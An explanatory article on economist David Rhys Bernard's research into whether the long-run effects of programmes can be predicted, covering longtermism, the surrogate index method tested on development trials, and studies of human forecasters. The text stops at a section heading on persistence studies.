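# David Rhys Bernard on predicting the long-run effects of actions

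## Who David Rhys Bernard is and what question the work addresses

David Rhys Bernard is an economist who studies whether anyone can predict the effects of an action years, decades or centuries later. Governments and charities depend on such predictions when they fund things like schooling, whose benefits take a long time to appear. The question matters most to people who want to improve the world centuries from now, because they choose between actions based on effects that nobody alive will see. If nobody can predict those effects, it is hard to see how they could guide a choice. Bernard measures how accurate predictions are over periods for which data exist, mostly one to twenty years, and asks what the results imply for much longer ones.

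### Longtermism and the washing-out objection

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, distinguish it from familiar concerns about climate change or poverty, which extend some decades or perhaps a century ahead, while longtermists consider thousands or even millions of years. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the stronger view that which actions are best depends mostly on their far-future effects. The argument relies on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive today, so even a small chance of making it go better can have a very large expected value.

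Critics reply that the effects wash out. Some mean that the effects fade. The discussant at a 2019 talk by Bernard mentioned a cash-transfer programme in Uganda whose recipients were no better off than the comparison group after nine years, but also cited two studies of programmes for the very poorest households in which the gains lasted. Other critics mean that the effects may persist but become impossible to foresee. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, Bernard illustrates this with a cash transfer. An analyst can estimate fairly confidently how the money affects a family's consumption and savings after one year. To estimate the effect after 50 years, the analyst would have to judge whether the transfer sets off lasting income growth, how it affects the children and grandchildren, and how the wider economy responds.

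Whether the far future matters most to a decision then depends on how fast the stakes grow and how fast the share of them that anyone can foresee shrinks. Suppose, for illustration, that the stakes double every century while the foreseeable share falls to a third of what it was. Each century then counts for two thirds as much as the one before, and the first three centuries hold about 70% of the foreseeable value. If the share instead falls only to three quarters each century, each century counts for 1.5 times as much as the one before, and the far future outweighs everything else. People can therefore agree that prediction gets harder with distance and still reach opposite conclusions about what to do.

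In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney built two simple models to compare the rates. Bernard put the objection in much the same terms in a 2020 research grant application. On this view, extreme uncertainty leaves the expected value of our options "mostly determined by their short-run impacts", however large the future may be. Bernard added that theoretical work existed but the empirical evidence was thin. Habryka (2020) reproduced the application in *November 2020*, a write-up of awards by the Long-Term Future Fund.

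Longtermism does not automatically fail if prediction is poor. Greaves and MacAskill point to "persistent states", conditions the world tends to stay in once it enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, and an action that prevents it has an effect that does not fade. This answers the claim about fading well, but it only partly answers the one about unpredictability, because somebody still has to judge whether a given action lowers the chance of extinction, and whether the future it preserves would be long and good. Bernard has called the ability to predict long-run effects "an important crux for me", but suspects that it matters more to people who already lean towards near-term causes than to those who lean longtermist.

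### Ten years before a hundred

How quickly predictions become less accurate as they reach further ahead is an empirical question. In the 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Bernard argued for getting ten-year predictions right before trying hundred-year ones, because nobody yet knew whether anyone could predict a programme's outcomes even five, ten or 20 years ahead. Failure at ten years would be a strong reason to distrust forecasts at a hundred, but success would be weaker evidence for trusting them, since much could still go wrong later. After a first test on two trials in Colombia, Bernard told the audience to be "pretty skeptical" of strong claims about effects 50 or 100 years away, and added that other disciplines probably had better methods than economics.

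The shorter range is also more practical because experiments can check the answers. In a randomized controlled trial (RCT), researchers randomly assign people to receive a programme or go without it. Since only chance separates the two groups at the start, the researchers can attribute later differences to the programme. The difference the programme makes to an outcome is the treatment effect. To compare different kinds of outcomes, such as income and exam marks, economists often state treatment effects in standard deviations of the control group, the people who went without the programme. The standard deviation measures how widely those people's results spread around their average. If exam marks in the control group have a standard deviation of 10 points and the programme raises the average mark by 2, the treatment effect is 0.2 standard deviations.

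Long trials can influence where a lot of money is donated. At the time of the talk, GiveWell, which recommends charities based on their cost-effectiveness, was recommending deworming charities mostly because of one RCT, run in part by the Nobel laureate Michael Kremer. The trial found that people who had received deworming treatment as children had higher incomes and consumed more food 15 years later. But Bernard pointed out that such trials are rare because researchers have to keep track of thousands of people for many years.

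### State forecasts and causal forecasts

Deworming also shows why ordinary forecasting skill may not be what a donor needs. A state forecast predicts what the world will be like, while a causal forecast predicts the difference an action will make compared with not taking it.

In an invented example, children who received deworming pills grow up to earn $110 a month, and those who did not earn $100. A forecaster who predicted $110 for the first group made a perfect state forecast, but may have believed that the pills do nothing and that everybody would earn $110. Another forecaster predicted $60 with the pills and $50 without them. Both predictions were far too low, but the $10 difference between them was correct, so a donor deciding whether to pay for deworming should have listened to the second forecaster.

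Bernard argues in a funding proposal on Manifund, *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, that most forecasting research concerns states of the world. But people who want to improve the world have to choose between actions, so they need to know what would happen with and without each action. He calls causal forecasts "impact forecasts".

Causal forecasts are also harder to check. Anyone can check a state forecast by waiting to see what happens, but checking a causal forecast also requires an estimate of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The control group of an RCT provides about the best estimate there is. No one can run an RCT of a programme to prevent extinction, because that would require assigning some human civilisations to the programme and others to a control group. RCTs can still provide evidence about how well people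 and statistical models predict causal effects in general, but applying that evidence to the causes that longtermists favour requires an argument by analogy.

### What earlier forecasts could teach

People have been making long-range forecasts for a long time, but Luke Muehlhauser's main finding in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) was that we can learn little from the old ones. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that wanted to know how far to trust its own predictions. He searched for systematic reviews of forecasts that reached at least ten years ahead, and commissioned a new one from researchers whose earlier work had been unusually transparent.

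Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 held that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can say how accurate a weather forecast must be to count as reliable. Another from the same year expected automation to have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser wondered whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and at nothing else would qualify. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, but precision did not always help. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, the reviewers found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

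The forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, and a reviewer cannot tell from words like "likely" or "possibly" whether a forecaster was overconfident. Someone who was right half the time was well calibrated if they had claimed to be 50% sure, but overconfident if they had claimed to be 90% sure.

The forecasts also lacked a baseline to compare them against, such as extending the past trend or polling educated members of the public. Without one, a string of correct forecasts may show only that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser saw little sign that the forecasters had much reason to try hard, since the people who ran or paid for even the most prominent exercises seemed not to have followed up on them.

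The psychologist Philip Tetlock had avoided most of these faults. He asked experts precise questions with fixed answer options, so he could compare their scores with random guessing. Some questions were about events 25 years ahead. But when he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so "long-term" in the published scores usually meant three to five years. Writers often cite this work for the claim that expert accuracy declines towards chance within five years. Muehlhauser checked the scores and found a smaller drop than he had assumed from hearing the claim. Tetlock and colleagues published more of the long-range results in 2023, after Bernard's research was well under way.

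This evidence had another gap for Bernard's purposes. Tetlock's experts predicted states of the world, such as whether a party would keep its majority two elections later or whether a country would spend a larger share of its budget on defence, rather than the effects of actions. Even if they had answered perfectly, a donor would still not know whether anyone can predict what a grant will achieve.

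Muehlhauser thought the ideal remedy was a series of experiments testing many forecasting methods on many long-range questions, but noted that each would take at least ten years to produce results. Bernard avoided this wait by using RCTs that had started years earlier. A statistical model or a human forecaster gets only the early results and has to predict the late ones, which researchers already have or soon will.

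### Career

Bernard studied philosophy, politics and economics at the University of Warwick, then took a master's in public policy and development at the Paris School of Economics, where he stayed for a doctorate supervised by Marc Gurgand. He received a Fulbright award to continue his doctoral research at the University of California, Berkeley. Fulbright's profile of him lists earlier work for the United Nations Development Programme and for several organisations close to effective altruism, including Giving What We Can and Rethink Priorities. According to the Paris School of Economics, he registered for the doctorate in 2018/2019 and defended his thesis on 12 September 2023. The jury included Edward Miguel of Berkeley, who had run the deworming trial with Kremer.

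Bernard's thesis, *Using experiments to evaluate non-experimental methods*, treats the result of an RCT as the right answer and tests whether a cheaper method can reproduce it. One strand of the research tests the surrogate index, a statistical prediction of long-run effects from several short-run outcomes, and led to Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*. Another strand, which the Long-Term Future Fund supported with up to $55,000, tests human forecasters. Bernard and the economist Eva Vivalt later wrote a chapter on forecasting the far future for the volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad.

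By late August 2023, two weeks before his defence, Bernard had left academia for Rethink Priorities. As a quantitative researcher on its Worldview Investigations Team, he wrote reports on how much weight far-future estimates deserve and on the case for prioritizing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. By May 2025 he was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. There he joined the cause prioritization team for global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and advanced AI, and led it for its final year. The most recent profile, from July 2026, appears with his post *You should turn your project into an organization* and lists him as program officer for capacity building in the same area.

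Coefficient had closed the cause prioritization team by May 2026, and Bernard explained why in a public comment. He wrote that the team "never really achieved product-market fit". In practice it did little of what most people would call cause prioritization, which is comparing causes and advising on where money should go. The staff who made grants on catastrophic risks already had wide remits, and they knew their fields and the people in them better than a separate research team could. So the team helped them with assorted projects and tried to improve the methods for evaluating grants. The leadership concluded that this work was not on course to answer its most important strategic questions, and that the team's members could do more good elsewhere.

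Bernard thought the same arrangement worked better on the global health side of Coefficient, where digging into new literatures and building quantitative models is more fruitful. He had trained in quantitative modelling, and by his account it was more useful in global health, which has hundreds of RCTs to draw on. This is one insider's account of how an organisation divides its work, and it doesn't address whether the far future is predictable. A separate worldview investigations team at Coefficient, unconnected with the one at Rethink Priorities, broke up in the same period because its members left for other jobs. That left little dedicated capacity for pure research on the catastrophic-risk side, although Bernard remarked that grantmaking there overlaps with research anyway. When he wrote, the leadership was still considering alternatives.

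## Predicting long-run effects from short-run data

Doctors who want to know whether an operation prolongs life may have to wait years. To find out sooner, they can measure how the operation changes the size of a tumour and combine that with what they know about how tumour size relates to survival. Tumour size then serves as a surrogate, a short-run outcome that stands in for the long-run one. Bernard explained in the 2019 talk that this often works in medicine because the treatment affects the long-run outcome in only one way. But a cash transfer or a school programme usually affects long-run outcomes in several ways.

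Athey, Chetty and colleagues get around this in *The Surrogate Index* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) by combining many short-run outcomes into one prediction. Drafts of the paper circulated from 2016, and Bernard was testing the method by 2019.

### How the surrogate index works

The method needs two datasets. One comes from a short trial and records who received the programme and how everyone was doing a year or two later, but not their long-run outcomes. The other is observational, such as a survey that followed households for many years, and must contain the same short-run outcomes as the trial, plus the long-run one. The people in it need not have taken part in the programme.

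Call the short-run outcomes S and the long-run outcome Y. From the observational data, the analyst estimates

h(s) = E[Y | S = s]

which is the average long-run outcome among people whose short-run outcomes were s. This function is the surrogate index. The analyst can estimate it with a simple regression or a machine-learning model, and can add baseline characteristics such as age or parents' education. The next step is to apply h to everyone in the trial, in both arms, and to treat the predictions as if they were real results. The estimated long-run effect is the average prediction in the treatment group minus the average prediction in the control group.

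In an invented example, a programme keeps children in school longer. In the observational data, people with 8 years of schooling earn $400 a month as adults, and each extra year is associated with another $40. In the trial, the control group averages 8 years of schooling and the treatment group 8.5. The index predicts $400 for the first group and $420 for the second, so the estimated effect is $20. But the programme also makes children more confident, which adds another $10 a month to their adult income. The true effect is therefore $30, and the index misses a third of it because nobody measured confidence.

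The surrogacy assumption rules out this kind of error. It requires that the treatment affect the long-run outcome only through the measured short-run outcomes, and that no unmeasured factor influence both the short-run outcomes and the long-run one. The second condition may fail if, for example, richer families keep their children in school longer and also find them better jobs. If a year of schooling by itself adds only $30, the extra half year adds $15, but the estimate based on the index is $20, which this time is too high.

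The method also assumes that the relationship between short-run and long-run outcomes is the same in both datasets. This would be false if the survey covered a city where schooling pays unusually well. Finally, the method assumes that the comparison between the trial's two groups is fair, which random assignment ensures.

An analyst who has only the two datasets cannot check surrogacy, because neither contains both the treatment and the long-run outcome. Athey and colleagues therefore used a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. They hid the long-run results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three other sites. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over the nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. They propose a "library" of such cases, so that a researcher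 studying a new job-training programme could look up which early outcomes had been enough to estimate long-run effects in the past.

### The Colombian cash transfers

Bernard's first test used two trials in poor districts of Bogotá, which together covered about 13,500 students. Families received cash if their children attended school. One version of the programme held back part of the money until the next year's enrolment, and another offered students $300 for finishing school and going on to tertiary education. The aim was to predict whether students had enrolled in tertiary education 12 years later, whether they had done so on time and whether they had graduated.

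Bernard hid the long-run results in one district and trained the index on the other, then swapped the districts. The predictions always fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval, and often close to its centre. The discussant at his talk thought this was an easy test, since two of the three programmes had long-run effects close to zero, and a method that tends to predict no effect would do well on those.

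Bernard then removed some of the short-run outcomes. When he kept only secondary-school enrolment from 2006 to 2008, the index estimates were all zero, while the trial estimates were increases of one to four percentage points. Adding information on who had repeated a year or dropped out did not help, and adding information on who had taken the school-leaving exam helped only a little. The full version had worked because it included a record of who had entered tertiary education by 2012, and everyone who had enrolled by then had also enrolled by 2016, the year of the final outcome.

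Bernard concluded that the method worked well over four or five years and poorly over about ten. The Colombian data cannot show how much of the decline is due to the longer time span itself, because the longer-run predictions were also based on much worse information. A richer survey in 2008, with questions about students' plans or savings, might have allowed better predictions. But the case illustrates the general difficulty that the most informative surrogates tend to appear late.

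### Nine trials

Bernard, Jojo Lee and Victor Yaneng Wang ran a broader test using nine trials from Latin America, South Asia and East Africa, with final results five to 20 years after treatment. The programmes included cash grants to small businesses in Sri Lanka, psychotherapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan, a scheme in Bangladesh that paid girls' families to delay marriage, and the Kenyan deworming trial. For each outcome, they calculated the effect the trial had found. They then trained an index on the control group alone, used it to predict the outcome for everyone, and compared the effect based on those predictions with the one the trial had found. Most of the trials had surveyed people several times, so the team could predict the same final result from earlier or later surveys. The main comparison covered 743 combinations of treatment, outcome and surrogates.

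They tried five ways of building the index, including their own, the M-lasso. A lasso is a regression that limits the total size of its coefficients. This forces many of them to zero, which removes variables that add little to the prediction, but it can also remove a surrogate that matters. If a programme greatly increases children's confidence, and confidence is only weakly related to income, a lasso that predicts income may drop confidence even though much of the programme's effect runs through it. The M-lasso (M for mediation) adds a second lasso, run on the trial data, to find the short-run outcomes that best distinguish treated people from untreated ones. It then fits an ordinary regression of the long-run outcome on every short-run outcome that either lasso selected. A longer version selects baseline characteristics in a similar way.

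All the methods gave estimates that were too low on average. For the M-lasso, the bias was -0.050 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.025. The average effect in the trials was 0.105, so the index captured only about half of it. The new algorithm was only slightly more accurate than simpler methods, with a typical error of 0.102, compared with 0.105 for a regression on all the surrogates and 0.110 for a regression on the single best one. This is rather discouraging for the idea that surrogacy becomes believable once there are enough surrogates, at least with the variables these trials collected. The researchers who designed the trials weren't planning to use a surrogate index and may not have measured the channels that mattered most.

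The index was also poor at distinguishing large effects from small ones. On average, when a trial result was 0.10 higher, the prediction was only 0.03 higher. Chance errors in the trial results would flatten this relationship somewhat even if the index were perfect, a problem that does not affect the average bias. Bernard and colleagues tried to rule out chance errors as the explanation by plotting the index's error against the trial result. But the index's error is the prediction minus the trial result, so this lowers the slope by exactly one and makes it no easier to separate chance errors from a flaw in the index.

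#### Why the estimates were too low

Bernard and colleagues offer two explanations. One is missing surrogates. These make the estimates too low only if the unmeasured channels affect the outcome in the same direction as the measured ones, as schooling and confidence do in the example above. That seems plausible for programmes that help people in several ways.

Their other explanation is less convincing. They say the predictions bunch too closely around the average, which shrinks the gap between the treatment and control groups. But even ideal predictions vary less than real outcomes, because they leave out luck. If surrogacy holds, luck averages out within each group, so the predicted gap is still the right size. The gap would be too small if the model's estimate of the link between, say, schooling and income were too weak, but bunched predictions alone do not show that it was.

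Adding baseline characteristics worsened the M-lasso's bias from -0.050 to -0.064, though it should have helped the model separate the effect of schooling from that of family wealth. This is probably because leaving out wealth exaggerates the value of schooling, which had partly offset the underestimate. Bernard and colleagues advise against relying on two errors to offset each other.

A better fit in the observational data did not reduce the bias either. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes ranged from almost zero to 0.92, and it was not clearly related to how well the index estimated the programme's effect. This reflects the difference between state and causal forecasts. A child's family background may predict adult income very well, but it does not help predict the programme's effect if the programme leaves it unchanged. So an analyst cannot judge a surrogate index by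 how accurately it predicts outcomes, which is the usual test of a predictive model.

Bernard had guessed in 2019 that the method would do better with simple programmes. The typical size of the error was 0.059 for simple programmes and 0.107 for complex ones, but with only 16 distinct treatments the difference was not statistically significant.

#### What the estimates are good for

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating an estimate from the index as a lower bound on the true benefit. In the 2019 talk, Bernard doubted that the estimates could bound the truth in any predictable way. There is still reason for doubt, because the bias varied a lot from case to case, with an average of -0.050 and a standard deviation of 0.089. If the bias follows a bell curve, nearly three in ten estimates are too high.

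Theory does not guarantee an underestimate either. The method is unbiased when its assumptions hold, and in a forum reply Bernard called the negative bias "purely an empirical result". *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021), a paper from Microsoft Research, describes a case where the bias is positive. In historical data, early success may attract further investment, which also improves the long-run outcome. The index attributes the whole improvement to the early success, so it overestimates the long-run effect of a new treatment.

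The index's one clear advantage is precision. Its standard errors were on average 52% of those in the long-run trials, because the predictions leave out much of the random variation in people's lives. Bernard and colleagues note that some researchers might therefore prefer the index even when they have the long-run data, and Bernard has said that econometrics "focuses too heavily on unbiasedness". On the paper's averages, however, the gain in precision outweighs the M-lasso's typical error of about 0.10 only when the trial's standard error is above roughly 0.12. For a trial that randomly assigns individuals to two equal groups, that means fewer than about 280 people.

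Bernard and colleagues posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2023. A reader named Geoffrey, a research assistant on an impact evaluation, liked it but found its contribution unclear. Geoffrey had read it as an introduction to the surrogate index and an application of it to development trials, and was surprised to learn that the M-lasso was meant to be the new part. Geoffrey had also expected a paper from the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford centre that published it, to discuss horizons of 100 or 1,000 years, and suggested trying the method on studies in economic history.

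Bernard did not address the first point. On the second, he agreed that longer horizons were the natural next step, and said he had looked for suitable datasets during his doctorate but had run out of time. He thought economic history belonged in a separate paper, given how economics journals work, and invited anyone interested to get in touch. He also said the team was about to submit the paper to journals, but no journal seems to have published it.

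### How fast the error grows

The 2023 paper was inconclusive about whether predictions get worse further into the future. The size of the error grew by 0.006 to 0.009 standard deviations for each additional year, depending on the method, and neither figure was statistically significant. For Rethink Priorities, Bernard reanalyzed eight of the nine trials, leaving out Bangladesh, to measure how the noise in the forecasts changes with the forecast horizon, which is the time between the latest information used in a forecast and the outcome it predicts. For example, using data from years one and three to predict a result in year ten gives a horizon of seven years.

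The average squared error of a set of forecasts equals the square of their bias, which is their mean error, plus the variance of their errors. Only the variance is noise, because anyone who knows the bias can correct for it. In the eight trials, the bias was -0.047, with a standard error of 0.027. Bernard added 0.047 to every forecast, which brought the mean error to zero, and then squared the remaining errors.

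He could not simply plot these against the horizon, because some questions are harder than others. A forecaster who predicts the price of oil next month and the population of France in 20 years will probably be more accurate about the population, but only because populations change slowly. People may also choose to make long-range forecasts only about easy things, and then accuracy will seem to stay steady at longer horizons when it doesn't. This can mislead anyone who studies human forecasters' records, and nobody has a good independent measure of how difficult a question is.

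Bernard solved this by comparing forecasts of the same outcome made at different times. With the deworming trial, for example, one can predict the effect on income in year ten from two years of data and again from six. The question is equally hard both times, so any difference in accuracy must come from the horizon or from chance. Few collections of forecasts allow this comparison, because most don't have several forecasts of each outcome made at different times.

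| Comparison | Rise in squared error per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Within the same question | 0.0009 | -0.0013 to 0.0031 |
| Across all questions | 0.0026 | -0.0006 to 0.0058 |

Both intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with noise that does not grow over these horizons. Bernard thinks more data would probably show some growth. Without the control for difficulty, the estimate is about three times as high. If difficulty explains the gap, the long-range questions in these trials were harder than the short-range ones, though the usual worry is that they are easier.

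Bernard calls an increase in squared error of 0.0009 a year very small. He compares it with a rule of thumb from psychology that an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, and calculates that the squared error would take 231 years to reach 0.2. He notes that the units differ. Using the same units shortens the time considerably, because a typical error of 0.2 standard deviations is a squared error of 0.04, which would be reached after about 46 years. After 20 years the squared error would be 0.018, a typical error of about 0.13, which is already more than the average effect in the nine trials. So even if the noise grows slowly, it may be much larger than the effects a donor would want to predict.

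These estimates probably make the method look more accurate than it is. Researchers tend to follow up after ten or 20 years when a programme had large early effects that they expected to last, and such effects are easier to predict from early data. Programmes whose effects vanish early, or appear only after decades, are less likely to get a long follow-up. In the 2019 talk, Bernard described the deworming trial's effects as large at first, absent in the middle and large again later, and expected the surrogate index to do poorly with such a pattern. He nevertheless extrapolated the estimated growth in noise over thousands of years to ask how much to discount predictions about the far future.

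### Checking observational estimates against trials

The surrogate index relies on observational data. In a related project, *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?* (2024), Bernard, Bryan and colleagues, including the economist Jonathan de Quidt, tested how far such data can be trusted to measure a programme's effect directly. They used 44 development trials in which some of the people offered a programme did not take it up, so they could estimate its effect twice from the same data. The random offer gave a trustworthy estimate. For the observational estimate, they ignored the randomization and compared people who took up the programme with people who did not, adjusting for the differences recorded in the surveys.

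The two nearly agreed on average. The January 2024 version gives a mean bias of -0.047 standard deviations for the best method, and Bernard has since quoted -0.025 from another version; neither is statistically significant. But the bias varied widely between individual studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. A researcher can subtract a known average bias but cannot tell whether a particular study is off by 0.2 in either direction, and a larger sample does not help. The team calculates that a trial with 148 people, who all follow their random assignment, gives a more precise answer than an observational study of unlimited size.

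## Evidence from human forecasters and from economic history

A surrogate index needs data on people followed for many years. Often no such data exist, so a funder has to rely on human judgment to predict a programme's later effects from its early results. Bernard's doctoral research also tested how accurate those predictions are.

### Predicting the results of seven trials

Bernard used seven RCTs that already had short-run results, typically from two years after the start, and would soon have results from years five to ten. Participants saw the short-run results and predicted the later treatment effects, which Bernard expected to have by spring 2023. Predicting year-ten results from year-two results amounted to an eight-year forecast. In his proposal on the funding website Manifund, he argued that these were real long-run forecasts because the participants could not know what had happened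 in a trial after year two.

This is mostly right. The participants did not know the later results, but they made their predictions at the end of the period rather than at its start. They could have known, for example, how fast the country's economy had since grown or what researchers had learned from similar programmes. Someone predicting the same results in year two would have had to guess these things, so the test was probably a little easier than a true eight-year forecast.

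Bernard wanted to know how accuracy changes with the forecast horizon, and when good forecasters do better than domain experts. In Tetlock's research on geopolitics, teams of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, had beaten domain experts. Bernard thought economics might be different, because economists' knowledge might make up for their lack of practice at forecasting.

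Bernard recruited academics through the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect predictions of what their studies will find. He recruited laypeople through Prolific, which pays members of the public to take part in research. For the third group, experienced forecasters, he looked for people with strong records on sites such as Metaculus. He started with the academics, partly because they are the ones who advise on policy. He also expected economics journals to care more about economists' views than about those of "uncredentialed superforecasters".

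The study led to a paper, *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), which reports a total of 511 participants and 25,980 forecasts, or about 50 each. The forecasts cover both short-run and long-run effects.

The experienced forecasters were hard to recruit. Bernard had planned to pay 30 of them $50 an hour for about two hours' work, and gave himself a 75% chance of finding that many if he got the money. He got the $3,000 but recruited fewer than 30 and spent only $1,100, which would have paid for 11 people at the planned rate. He wrote afterwards that he had been "significantly overconfident", had underestimated how busy good forecasters are, and would offer at least $100 an hour another time.

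He had worried that a group much smaller than 30 would be too small to compare with the others. Staff at the prediction platform had told him that 15 to 20 experts are usually enough for a reasonable average forecast, but that comparing types of forecaster takes more. He did find statistically significant differences, but a small group can still give misleading results, especially if the forecasters who accept $50 an hour differ from those who turn it down.

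### Who predicted best

Academics and experienced forecasters both did better than laypeople on every measure Bernard tried. Whether the forecasters did better than the academics depended on how he scored them.

The simpler measure, absolute error, is the distance between a person's central guess and the result. The log score uses the whole range of possibilities the person described. It is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so higher is better, and the best score is zero.

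Suppose two people both guess that a programme's long-run effect will be 0.20 standard deviations. One is nearly certain and gives a 96% chance that the effect is between 0.10 and 0.30, with 2% for anything lower and 2% for anything higher. The other gives that range only a 50% chance, with 25% on either side. The trial then finds an effect of 0.05. Both people have an absolute error of 0.15, but the confident one gets a log score of ln(0.02), or about -3.9, while the cautious one gets ln(0.25), or about -1.4. If the trial had found 0.20, the confident person would have scored better, with about -0.04 against -0.7.

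People get the best expected log score by giving the probabilities they believe. If the effect fell in the middle range only half the time, with the rest split evenly between high and low, the confident person would average about -2.0 and the cautious one about -1.0.

The forecasters beat the academics on the log score, which Bernard preferred, but did not differ significantly from them on absolute error. He concluded that the forecasters were better at describing the range of likely effects, but no better at identifying the most likely effect in that range. The group of forecasters was so small that the study could have missed a modest advantage in their central guesses.

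Much of the forecasters' lead seems to come from better calibration. All three groups were overconfident, but the forecasters were the least overconfident.

The forecasters were better than the economists at judging how wrong their predictions might be, but how much this matters depends on the decision. A donor choosing between two grants mostly needs to know which has the larger expected effect, and judging by the central guesses, an economist's prediction is about as useful for that as a forecaster's. But a donor deciding how far a new prediction should change their existing opinion of a programme needs to know how large the prediction's error might be.

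#### Simple rules and extra information

The 2024 paper also found, less encouragingly, that neither the academics nor the experienced forecasters consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Such a benchmark might assume, for example, that the long-run effect will equal the short-run one. Unlike most of the old forecasts that Muehlhauser reviewed, these can be compared with a baseline, and it is not clear that expert judgment improves on it much. Combining many people's forecasts did help, as it usually does, because some of their errors cancel out.

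Bernard's study also tested ways to improve the forecasts by giving randomly chosen participants advice on good forecasting practice, more details about the programme, or information about the place where the trial was run. It found no evidence that any of these made people more accurate. This counts against the idea that long-run predictions are poor mainly because forecasters lack some easily supplied facts. It does not show that research on a programme is useless, because participants only read some extra text in a survey, which is much less than spending months on a question. *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* calls the forecasting of long-run events "extremely difficult" and better performance "somewhat intractable".

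All 25,980 predictions are about the same seven trials, so a single programme with a surprising effect could make thousands of them wrong at once. This matters less for the comparison between groups, because everyone was predicting the same trials. But seven trials are very few for a general claim about how accurately people predict long-run effects. They are also few for measuring how accuracy declines as the horizon lengthens, which was Bernard's other question. Later, at Rethink Priorities, he took his figure for that decline from the surrogate index.

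A larger dataset supports some of these findings. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt examined all 100 projects posted on the prediction platform from 2020 to 2024. These drew 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Academics were again more accurate than non-academics, though only slightly, and expertise in a study's field did not help. Any advantage academics have may therefore come from a general sense of how large effects in social science tend to be.

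DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that people overestimate treatment effects on average, whereas the surrogate index underestimated them. Yet the average human forecast was "quite predictive" of the result, unlike the index's estimates. If every forecast is too high by a similar amount, this does little harm to a donor's ranking of programmes. But the two sets of studies are not directly comparable, because the platform hosts many kinds of social science projects, while Bernard's trials all ran for at least five years.

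### From ten years to fifty

Records of longer-term forecasts exist, but they are state forecasts. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined predictions that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next five, ten and 25 years. They chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they had no such advantage in predicting changes to national borders.

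The results are limited evidence about prediction in general because the forecasts covered subjects that change slowly. Most borders stay the same in most decades, so a forecaster who always predicts no change will usually be right.

Economists can test forecasts over longer horizons by running statistical models on old data. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West (2024) did this for ten macroeconomic variables in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, using long annual records from several countries. Some simple models were reasonably well calibrated at ten and 25 years, but none was at 50 years.

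Forecasts can be well calibrated at 25 years and still be too imprecise to help anyone decide what to do. For example, a model's predicted range for average income might run from half to four times the current level. The failure at 50 years is harder to interpret, because even 150 years of records contain only three separate 50-year periods. Adding countries helps only a limited amount, since a world war or a depression affects many of them at once.

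It is also unclear what poor state forecasts imply for causal ones. Causal forecasts are easier in one respect, because events that affect everybody can cancel out. We can predict that children who avoid a disabling disease will grow up healthier than those who catch it without knowing how rich Kenya will be in 50 years. But other effects depend on the state of the world. An extra year of school might raise someone's income a lot in an economy with many office jobs and hardly at all in one without them, so predicting the effect requires predicting the economy.

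Bernard and Vivalt discuss the evidence on long-run forecasting in "What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?", their chapter in the volume edited by Greaves and colleagues. According to *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, a critical review of the volume on the Effective Altruism Forum, they think the evidence is "mostly silent" on whether anyone can make very long-run forecasts.

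The reviewer agrees, but thinks this lack of evidence is to be expected and should not stop people from trying to influence the far future. The reviewer was looking for ideas that would change what longtermist organisations do, and found none in the chapter.

The reviewer is right that a lack of evidence about hundred-year forecasts doesn't show that they fail. Nobody could have that evidence yet, since it would require a large set of precise forecasts from the 1920s or earlier, with probabilities attached. But a donor who chooses a far-future project over a programme supported by a good RCT gives up a fairly well-established benefit. If the record of long-range forecasting doesn't show whether such forecasts work, the case for choosing the far-future project has to rest on other arguments.

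### What persistence studies can show

Economic history offers a different kind of evidence, covering centuries. A persistence study links an event or condition from generations ago to outcomes today. The researcher measures how strongly the event affected different places or groups, measures an outcome among the people who live there now or descend from them, and checks whether the two are related after accounting for other differences.

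Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, combined modern surveys with estimates of how many people slave traders took from each ethnic group. Members of the groups that lost the most people were less likely to trust their relatives, their neighbours and their local government. One explanation is that people learned to be suspicious when a neighbour might sell them, and taught their children to be suspicious too.

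Causation could also run the other way, if groups that were already mistrustful sold more of their own members. Nunn and Wantchekon therefore used a group's distance from the coast as a natural experiment. Slave traders took more people from groups near the sea, and nobody had chosen where to live based on how much they trusted each other. But living near the coast may have affected trust in other ways, such as through more contact with Europeans later. Nunn and Wantchekon checked this by looking outside Africa, where they did not find the same relationship between distance from the coast and trust.

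If the result is right, the transatlantic slave trade's effects on trust lasted well over a hundred years after it ended in the nineteenth century. This matters for the washing-out objection because it would contradict the claim that effects on a society always fade within a generation or two.

#### How strong the evidence is

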